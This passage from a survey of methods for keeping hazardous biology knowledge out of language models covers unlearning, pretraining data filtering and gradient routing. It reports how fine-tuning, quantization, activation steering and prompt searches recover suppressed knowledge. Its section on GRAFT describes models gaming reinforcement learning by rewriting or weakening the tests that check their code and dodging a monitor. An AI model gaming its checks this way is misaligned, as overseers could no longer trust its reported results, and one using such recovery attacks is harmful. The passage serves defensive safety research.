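|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking gave the best balance between removing the knowledge and keeping the model useful, and it withstood prompt attacks almost completely. Tampering with the model then restored nearly all of the knowledge, and sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the leading methods. TAR (tamper attack resistance) appears to be the exception, but its conversation score shows that the model could barely produce fluent text, so there was not much left to recover.

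Some of this fine-tuning used papers from the forget set, which Li and colleagues had drawn on to write the questions, so the attack could have taught the model the answers afresh. That seems unlikely to explain much of a 40-point jump in so few steps, and it can't explain the recoveries after fine-tuning on harmless text.

Quantization can also undo a repair, without any further training. It compresses a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, and people often use it to run models on cheaper hardware. Yoon and colleagues cite 2025 work by another group, also led by a Zhang, showing that quantization can bring back supposedly forgotten content. The likely reason is that unlearning methods change each weight only slightly, to preserve the rest of the model, so rounding can give many weights the same values they would have had without the repair.

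### The wrapper account

In 2023, before most of these tests, Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" to a model. They had fine-tuned small models on artificial tasks simple enough for them to examine the mechanism. If their conclusion also holds for unlearning, the repair adds a wrapper without deleting anything, which would explain the recoveries.

The best evidence that the knowledge remained in the weights comes from recovering it without retraining. Łucki and colleagues identified the direction in which RMU had shifted the activations and cancelled that shift while the model was running. The model's biology score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. They had run questions about hazardous biology through the model to find the direction, but they had not trained it on them or changed any weights, so the knowledge must have already been there.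 In another test, they looked for the weights responsible for suppressing the knowledge. These made up 0.9% of all weights for RMU and a little over 2% for NPO and refusal training. Disabling them raised every model's score by at least ten points.

Deeb and Roger also built a wrapper on purpose. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. Then they froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half, which could hide the birthdays but not delete them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. After they retrained the model on some of the birthdays, its accuracy on the others rose to 83%, which shows that their test can detect a wrapper.

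The account would also explain why the invented birthdays did disappear. If fine-tuning adds only a thin layer on top of a model, more fine-tuning can remove the facts stored in that layer, while knowledge from pretraining lies underneath. But the account describes what happens more than it identifies a mechanism. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls the reason for the weakness "poorly understood" and proposes making unlearning last by acting on minor components of a model's activations.

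### What a recovery test can prove

If retraining a model on some facts brings back other, independent facts, the weights must still have held them. A model could plausibly infer a missing general principle of biology from related knowledge, but not the exact year of an event or a stranger's date of birth. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. After retraining on some of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest.

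An attack that recovers nothing is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a better attack may turn up later. RMU is an example. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would break their unlearned model. It had found nothing after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, although the same search broke the original model in under 50 steps. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, and these did hardly better than chance. They concluded that the method did more than hide the information. Six months later, Łucki and colleagues adapted the prompt search to RMU and raised the unlearned model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues had already reported that further training on cybersecurity text restored the knowledge, and they recommended the method only for closed models.

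Even the test with independent facts can miss knowledge that remains in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. The knowledge could also be accessible only through a secret trigger, as with the backdoors that no efficient test can find. The test also applies only to facts, because a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces, so researchers can't retrain a model on half of it and check whether the other half returns.

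### Stronger defenses since 2025

Later methods try to anticipate the attacker. TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them, which takes a lot of computation. Another approach, which needs less computation, adds sharpness-aware minimization to NPO. At each step, it finds the small change to the weights that would do most to undo the unlearning, then trains the model so that the knowledge stays removed even after that change. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that this approach resists attacks as well as TAR does.

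Neither has held up well in independent tests. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models protected by ten earlier defenses and counted the steps until each scored above 60% on WMDP biology. They used five learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. At the highest rate, RMU and circuit breaking each lasted 23 steps on average, the sharpness-aware version of NPO 63, and TAR 66. At the lowest rate, some defenses lasted more than 500 steps, so testing only at that rate would have made them look much stronger.

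At the highest rate, a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data lasted longest, at 126 steps. The comparison is rough because that model was built differently from the others.

Unlike Deeb and Roger's numbers, these step counts mainly show how little fine-tuning an attacker needs to get a capable model. They show less about whether the knowledge was still there beforehand, because fine-tuning also improved the score of a model that had nothing suppressed. An unprotected Llama model started at 48.2% in this test and needed ten steps to pass 60%. The fine-tuning may have taught it biology or just given it practice with the format.

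Rosati and colleagues then built their own defense, SpecDef, which makes the model hard to train. It multiplies certain components of the weights by a large number, such as 10,000, and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model gives practically the same answers as before. But fine-tuning reduces the error in small steps, and the multiplication makes the error so sensitive to changes in the weights that ordinary steps overshoot and wreck the model. With a large enough multiplier, every standard training method they tried broke the model before it could relearn the biology, including on a model with 20 billion parameters.

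Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the defense can restore normal training by making the model larger, with computation that grows only in proportion to the added size. If the defender squares the multiplier, the attacker needs only twice as many extra layers. The theorem covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down, and they conclude that future defenses will have to work in some other way. It doesn't rule out a method that deletes the knowledge. Others have tried training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one, which is closer to retraining than to repair.

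Prospects are better for closed models, where attackers usually have only prompts. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that withstood four kinds of attack requiring no access to the weights, including rephrased questions and automated searches for prompts, and it outperformed every rival method on several of them. Its protection weakened when an attacker could fine-tune the model on the forgotten data. The tests also used small models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and a benchmark of invented authors that the models had learned about through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that knowledge learned this way is unusually easy to remove, so it is unclear how well BLADE would remove virology knowledge learned during pretraining.

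## Language models trained from scratch without hazardous text

If a model was never trained on a hazardous text, an attacker has nothing from that text to recover and has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. Testing this is expensive because researchers have to train the same model at least twice, with and without the suspect documents. O'Brien and colleagues did so for *Deep Ignorance* under a $476,000 computing contract. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the unfiltered one could answer about half of the WMDP biology questions that unlearning researchers use.

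Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mix that added scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of instructions with good responses. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, and kept the other training settings the same. Any large difference in the models' knowledge should therefore come from the missing documents.

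### A word list and a classifier

The first of the filter's two steps checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, the team had Meta's Llama 3.3 model extract terms from more than 15,000 papers on hazardous topics and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, and "bioinformatics". A document with fewer than two of the terms passes without further checks. About 92% of the web pages passed this way.

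The second step uses ModernBERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to tell hazardous biology from other text. It estimates the probability that each passage in the documents flagged by the word list is hazardous. The team removed a document if any passage scored above 0.0105. A version with a cutoff of 0.5 removed only 0.94% of the web pages.

The team combined these steps differently for their two main models. For the "strong filter" model, they removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the documents in the closing mix. For the "weak filter" model, they removed the same web pages but used the classifier to review the closing mix, and removed only 4.96% of it.

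Even the weak filter made obvious mistakes. A random sample of the documents it removed included a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

The most thorough version of the filter needed 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training a model, but a little under a fifth as many chip-hours. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, while training one model took about five days on 128. The filtering chips were probably idle for part of that time, since ordinary processors do the word matching. A developer can also filter a corpus once and train many models on it.

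### What the filtered models knew

A model can guess the answers to many of WMDP's biology questions from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also showed three other language models only the options, and all three picked the right one for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The team removed those questions and kept the other 868.

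The researchers also added a harder completion test. They gave the model only the question and checked which of the four answers it rated as the most probable continuation. Random guessing gets 25% on this test too.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | MMLU (57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
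| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the completion test, the strong-filter model did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, both filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may come from skill at spotting plausible options, which filtering would not remove.

A model could also score badly because it had seen too few multiple-choice questions. The team checked this by giving the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model about 99,000 more questions, which it had screened with the word list to remove hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points, so the gap remained.

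The general scores barely changed, even though the filter removed about a twelfth of the web pages. The weak-filter model's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it may well be due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. That seems right for the subjects they tested, but broad exams could easily miss a loss in a narrow field such as public health, whose papers the filter often removed.

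### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, and in one version they also trained the model against simulated attacks.

Filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking against people who can only write prompts. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the completion test. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with answers, but filtering was better on average against an automated search for a prompt that draws out correct answers. A developer who keeps the weights private could therefore get similar protection from circuit breaking without training a new model.

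Filtering resisted attacks much better than circuit breaking when attackers could change the weights. The team fine-tuned every model on WMDP's collection of hazardous-topic papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two chips. The circuit-breaking models soon returned to the unfiltered model's level of hazardous knowledge. The filtered models gained some too, but were still below that level at the end.

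The team then repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking again failed quickly, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject, since training on harmless text can bring out knowledge a model already has but can't teach it virology it never learned.

One of these filtered models lasted only 126 steps in the later test by Rosati and colleagues, who used a high learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues had used a single, fairly low rate and warned that other attacks would probably work better than theirs.

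### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering keeps facts out of a model but doesn't stop it from understanding them when they appear in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a difficult multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

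A chatbot with a search tool is in much the same position, although a real search may not find the right passage. Any filtered model that is good at reading scientific papers will probably have this weakness, because it learns that skill from harmless papers that a developer wants to keep.

Circuit breaking did better here because it works whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt. Models with this protection mostly failed the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best results across the attacks the team tested individually.

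No defense, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking, withstood a two-stage attack in which the team fine-tuned a model and then put the abstract in the prompt. This fits the earlier results, since fine-tuning quickly disables circuit breaking, and filtering alone doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt.

For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model for all users and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

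### Teaching false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model wrong facts about dangerous biology, which they expected would make it even harder to retrain than a model taught nothing. They had Claude write two altered versions of WMDP's hazardous-topic papers. One changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways a layperson would not notice. The other kept the subject of each paragraph, such as anthrax, but replaced everything about it with garbled high-school cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the last stage of the strong-filter model's training.

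The false documents slightly slowed later fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions. On the other tests they gave no benefit and often raised the model's score, which is odd for documents containing wrong facts. The team suspects that the documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also think that the documents, which Claude rewrote one at a time, didn't form a consistent false picture that the model could learn. Anthropic had some earlier success planting false beliefs this way, so the idea may still work with more carefully designed documents.

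### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers tried six ways of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that they could remove it. They had no labeled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones to test these methods on. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

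Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest at 0.96, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model the team had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94, so the team used it instead. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because the margin over random guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The same calculation for O'Brien's models, on all the biology questions including the guessable ones, gives fairly similar reductions of 46% for the strong filter and 42% for the weak one. But Anthropic's unfiltered model was only a little better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about capable models. Scores for prose, code and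 general knowledge did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that a two-step filter combining the small classifier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed. Sonnet was the best classifier in their tests, but the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents used for testing. If so, a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter, and the only reliable check is to train a model on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or prompts could restore what their filter had removed.

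### How much a filter misses

The number of hazardous documents that get past a filter depends on its precision and recall. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien's "hazardous biology classifier" has 44% precision at 98% recall and led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. All three figures in fact describe the word list on its own, without the ModernBERT classifier. The word list removed 8.42% of web pages.

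Out of every 10,000 web pages, the word list flags 842. If 44% of those are truly hazardous, that makes about 370 hazardous pages and 472 harmless ones. The 370 are 98% of all the hazardous pages, so there must be about 378 in total, and about 8 get through. In general, if $f$ is the flagged share, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall, the missed share of the corpus is

$$f\,P\,\frac{1-R}{R} = 0.0842 \times 0.44 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.0008$$

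or 0.08%. O'Brien's corpus had about 410 million web pages, so roughly 310,000 hazardous ones would have remained. If these were of average length, they contained about 0.4 billion of the 500 billion tokens.

This estimate assumes that the word list performs as well on the web as it did in testing, which is doubtful. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web, and many of the harmless ones were biology papers or pages that the list had already flagged. The list's precision on web pages is probably much lower. The classifier with its cutoff at 0.5 removed only 0.94% of the pages. If that is close to the true amount of hazardous text that the list caught, the list's precision was about 11%. It would then have discarded far more harmless pages than the estimate suggests, but missed fewer hazardous ones, about 0.02% of the corpus, because there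 were fewer to find.

An error in recall would matter more. If the word list caught 90% of the hazardous pages instead of 98%, with precision still at 44%, the missed share would rise to about 0.4%, or 2 billion tokens. Recall could well be lower on the web, because the terms came from scientific papers, and people may explain the same thing in plainer words in a forum post.

Even 0.4 billion tokens is more than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest fine-tuning attack, yet the strong-filter model did no better than guessing on the completion test. Either the estimate is too high, or a model learns much less from hazardous text scattered among a thousand times as much ordinary text than from a concentrated set of expert papers. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models learn more from each example, so a small number of missed documents could eventually be enough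 to teach them hazardous knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of whole documents

By the same estimate, more than half of the pages that the word list removed were harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that much of this loss comes from filtering whole documents. Document filters can also leave in unwanted text, as Radford saw in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on.

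Rathi and Radford tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. Filtering out whole documents therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical phrases in the documents that remain.

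Their alternative marks individual tokens and leaves the medical ones out of the prediction error that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t (1 - m_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the token. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other.

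They tested two versions. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the sentence "She had to insert the catheter by candlelight", the model never learns to produce "insert the catheter", but it does learn to predict "by candlelight" after reading those words. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the phrase. This is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the text.

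Labeling every token by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable topics. They found 600 medical features in an open model from Google. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were strongly active, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. Labeling a whole corpus this way would have taken far too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier with 224 million parameters.

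They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. For each filtered model, they estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to match it. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

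The 7,000-fold figure has two weaknesses. The largest model used a little under 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest, so the estimate appears to extend the trend line well below the computation used for any unfiltered model that Rathi and Radford trained. They point out that loss masking directly interferes with predicting medical tokens, so this measure favors their method.

Other tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering cut the correctness of answers to common health questions by a factor of ten or more, and document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in less related subjects.

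Filtering works better when it starts early in training and the labels are accurate. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective. Randomly changing even a small share of the labels also weakened it considerably. A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by flagging far more text than necessary, but then needs a larger model to recover the lost general ability.

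### Filtering compared with unlearning

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they treated unfiltered models with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as much medical text to undo as RMU. Loss masking took three times as much as RMU, and document filtering took one and a half times as much.

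That last number is surprisingly low. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering outperformed earlier repair methods more than tenfold. Shilov and colleagues, using a 254-million-parameter model and biology articles from Wikipedia, needed 13 million tokens to undo RMU and 85 to 92 million to undo document filtering at two strengths, a ratio of about seven. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. One likely reason for the gap is that O'Brien and colleagues set their filter to catch nearly everything, whereas Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance precision and recall.

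Filtering kept medical knowledge out of larger models more effectively, but an attacker also needed less medical text to restore it, relative to the computation used in pretraining. This relative amount fell with model size for every protection method, most steeply for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew.

### Can an ignorant model learn to refuse?

A developer may want a filtered model to refuse dangerous questions instead of inventing answers like the one about botulism. Filtering might make this refusal training harder, because a model may need to understand a subject to recognize questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

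The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why the small models they tested could separate medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse everything in the filtered field, but probably couldn't teach it to answer questions about one part of that field and refuse questions about another.

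### Why filtering may not hold as models improve

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger of a filtered model that can look things up, reasoning in a footnote that anyone with a search tool could find the information without the model. By autumn 2026, O'Brien had changed position. AI agents now greatly speed up the work of people who already know how to program, so it no longer seems safe to assume that a model adds little for someone who could find the facts alone.

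O'Brien now warns that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable, because attackers can still fine-tune an open model on the missing subject or put the relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien thinks *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic, and that developers of open models need methods that stop a model from learning the dangerous subject later or reasoning about it in a prompt. The warning also has experimental support, since the two-stage attack beat every defense in the original experiments.

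More capable models may also depend less on hazardous text. They might work out missing facts from the ordinary chemistry and biology that no developer wants to remove or, as Rathi and Radford suggest, learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Neither effect would have shown up in experiments with models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Rathi and Radford still expect filtering to be useful then, because a model that has to reason its way to a dangerous answer produces more text that a monitoring system could flag. This benefit exists only when the developer runs the model and can monitor its output.

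## Suppressing or isolating knowledge while pretraining runs

A model learns from the hazardous documents that a filter misses just as it learns from any others. With some newer methods, developers can also use the documents that a classifier catches, either to collect hazardous knowledge in a part of the model that they later delete or to train the model against the subject while it learns everything else. Alternatively, they can wait until pretraining is over and then copy only the wanted abilities into a new model.

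### Giving a subject its own weights

An ordinary training step changes nearly every weight a little. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights each piece of text can change. In its simplest form, their method adds a mask to the training step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m(x_t)\odot\nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_t)$$

The mask $m(x_t)$ holds one number for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For flagged text, the mask is 1 for a small set of reserved weights and 0 for the rest, so training on that text changes only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

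Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from the forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When every forest story was labeled, filtering resisted retraining better than routing did. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering, even after the team retrained the model on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the effect grew as the team routed more data.

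Routing still works when some labels are missing, even though unlabeled forest stories can change any weight. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The labeled stories build features in the reserved weights that help predict forest stories in general. Those features are also active on unlabeled forest stories and already predict part of them, so the remaining error is smaller and the other weights have less to learn. In another test, the team routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's activations, and that position came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento as well. An alternative design that ran only labeled forest stories through the reserved part failed whenever labels were missing, which fits the explanation.

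The first test on hazardous knowledge gave a less clear result. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved region raised the prediction error on ordinary web text slightly more than on papers about hazardous biology. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and did some retraining on two of the papers, far fewer than an attacker would have. The error was still 0.18 above its original level on the papers, compared with 0.03 on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

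### How much gets past a bad label

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called SGTM (selective gradient masking), which reserves a few neurons and attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) in every layer. Training on flagged text updates only the reserved weights. For text classified as harmless with high confidence, SGTM switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text the classifier is unsure about updates the whole model as usual, and for this text the method depends on absorption.

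They measured how well absorption works by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

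Biology is harder to isolate than Spanish, which shares few words with English, because it overlaps much more with neighboring subjects. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues labeled articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier and compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. On the neighboring subjects, the model did better with SGTM than with the strict filter, but worse than with the weak one. SGTM also slowed learning of general knowledge about as much as cutting the training computation by 5% would.

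Undoing SGTM by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as undoing the strict filter. SGTM may resist partly because its model is slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early to match its general ability, and the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning. SGTM's main advantage is therefore that it resists fine-tuning as well as a strict filter does while losing less chemistry and medicine. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when somebody puts the missing facts in the prompt.

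### One training run, several models

Filtering removes knowledge for every user, so if virology is filtered out, vaccine researchers lose it too. A developer could train a separate filtered model for each group, but each would need its own pretraining run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get all of these models from one run.

Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), works on the blocks in each layer that process one token at a time. It keeps a large core block and adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

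$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main test the rest of the model learned from only about half of such batches. Letting it learn from more of them improves the model in general and also leaves more virology behind when the module is off. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core works with or without it.

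For the main test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. They compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained without the four subjects and four trained on one subject each.

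Each model's score is its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through its training. Even a model that has never seen a subject scores well above zero, because knowing English helps it predict the text. In a smaller test on children's stories, filtered models scored 0.78 on topics missing from their data, and GRAM scored 0.77 with the matching modules off. A short round of fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.86. Fine-tuning returned a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, to 0.98.

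Results were similar for the 800-million-parameter models. GRAM came close to the filtered models on general text, on the subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lose, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. It needed one training run where filtering needed five, which cut the training computation to a fifth. It would save no computation for a developer who wants only one filtered model, but it could save more for a developer who wants more versions, since four modules allow 16 combinations. GRAM's virology score held up with all four modules switched on.

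A simpler alternative to GRAM is to train one model without the sensitive subjects, freeze it, and then train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. With complete labels, this method matched GRAM for the same compute, although performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once. The methods differed more when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels from models with 400 million parameters. With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, while the filtered model and the one with adapters both scored 0.85. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

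GRAM also stayed close to filtering as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more at larger sizes. Roland and colleagues ran each of the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better than the trend predicted on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. They attributed this to a change in how they combined updates from different batches, which they had not offset elsewhere. They also attacked every model with the same half a million tokens per subject. That is a much smaller share of a large model's training data, so the larger models' greater resistance partly reflects a weaker attack.

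If this works in commercial models, a company could use one deployed model and switch on virology knowledge for approved laboratories while leaving it off for the public. The company could also delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. SGTM is a simpler version that provides one model before deletion and another after. But subjects that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives post-training, which every chatbot goes through.

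### Routing cheating instead of knowledge

The same idea may help with behavior a model learns during reinforcement learning. A model can earn reward in ways its developers did not intend, for instance by rewriting the test that checks its code. Developers can use a monitor to catch and penalize this cheating, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor to choose which parameters each attempt updates and leaves the reward unchanged. GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two adapters. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the second adapter, and all other attempts update both. After training, the second adapter is deleted. Because being flagged does not lower the reward, the model gets no extra reward for evading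 the monitor.

They tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with arithmetic puzzles in which the model also returned the code that checked its answer. The monitor could detect only one way of cheating, returning a test that always passes. When the researchers penalized that, the model stopped doing it and instead deleted one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once they deleted the second adapter. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the share the model solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. With the same two adapters but no routing, the model cheated in about 22% of attempts.

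Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on example coding sessions, half of which involved cheating, and labeled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When told to cheat, the trained model did so in none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated in about 30%, roughly as often as the model had before fine-tuning. Filtering had avoided teaching the model to cheat but had not reduced its existing tendency to do so. The researchers trained only one model per method, and most methods did about equally well when the model was not told to cheat.

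These results don't settle whether absorption makes routing work. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for it weak. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, but informal tests with GRAFT showed no such clear split. A simpler explanation for the puzzle results is that a model already earning full reward from one cheat gains little from discovering others. The method can also backfire, because a model that cheats in every attempt never produces an honest solution for the first adapter to learn from.

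### Training against the removed documents

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, reserves no weights. It starts with an ordinary document filter, which in their experiments removes the most medical fifth of a web corpus. Then, after every 50 steps of normal pretraining, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta; x_F)$$

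Here $x_F$ is a batch of medical text and $c$ sets the strength of the step. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting that text, so researchers call this gradient ascent. The step adds about 2% to the computation.

Gradient ascent has a poor reputation for repairing finished models because it tends to damage general abilities. Glarou and Jaggi suggest it does less harm during pretraining because ordinary training keeps rebuilding whatever is useful elsewhere. None of the six more elaborate ways they tried of suppressing the medical text gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

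The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns give the change in prediction error compared with an unfiltered model, so lower numbers mean less damage. The last column gives how much medical text an attacker needs to match the unfiltered model.

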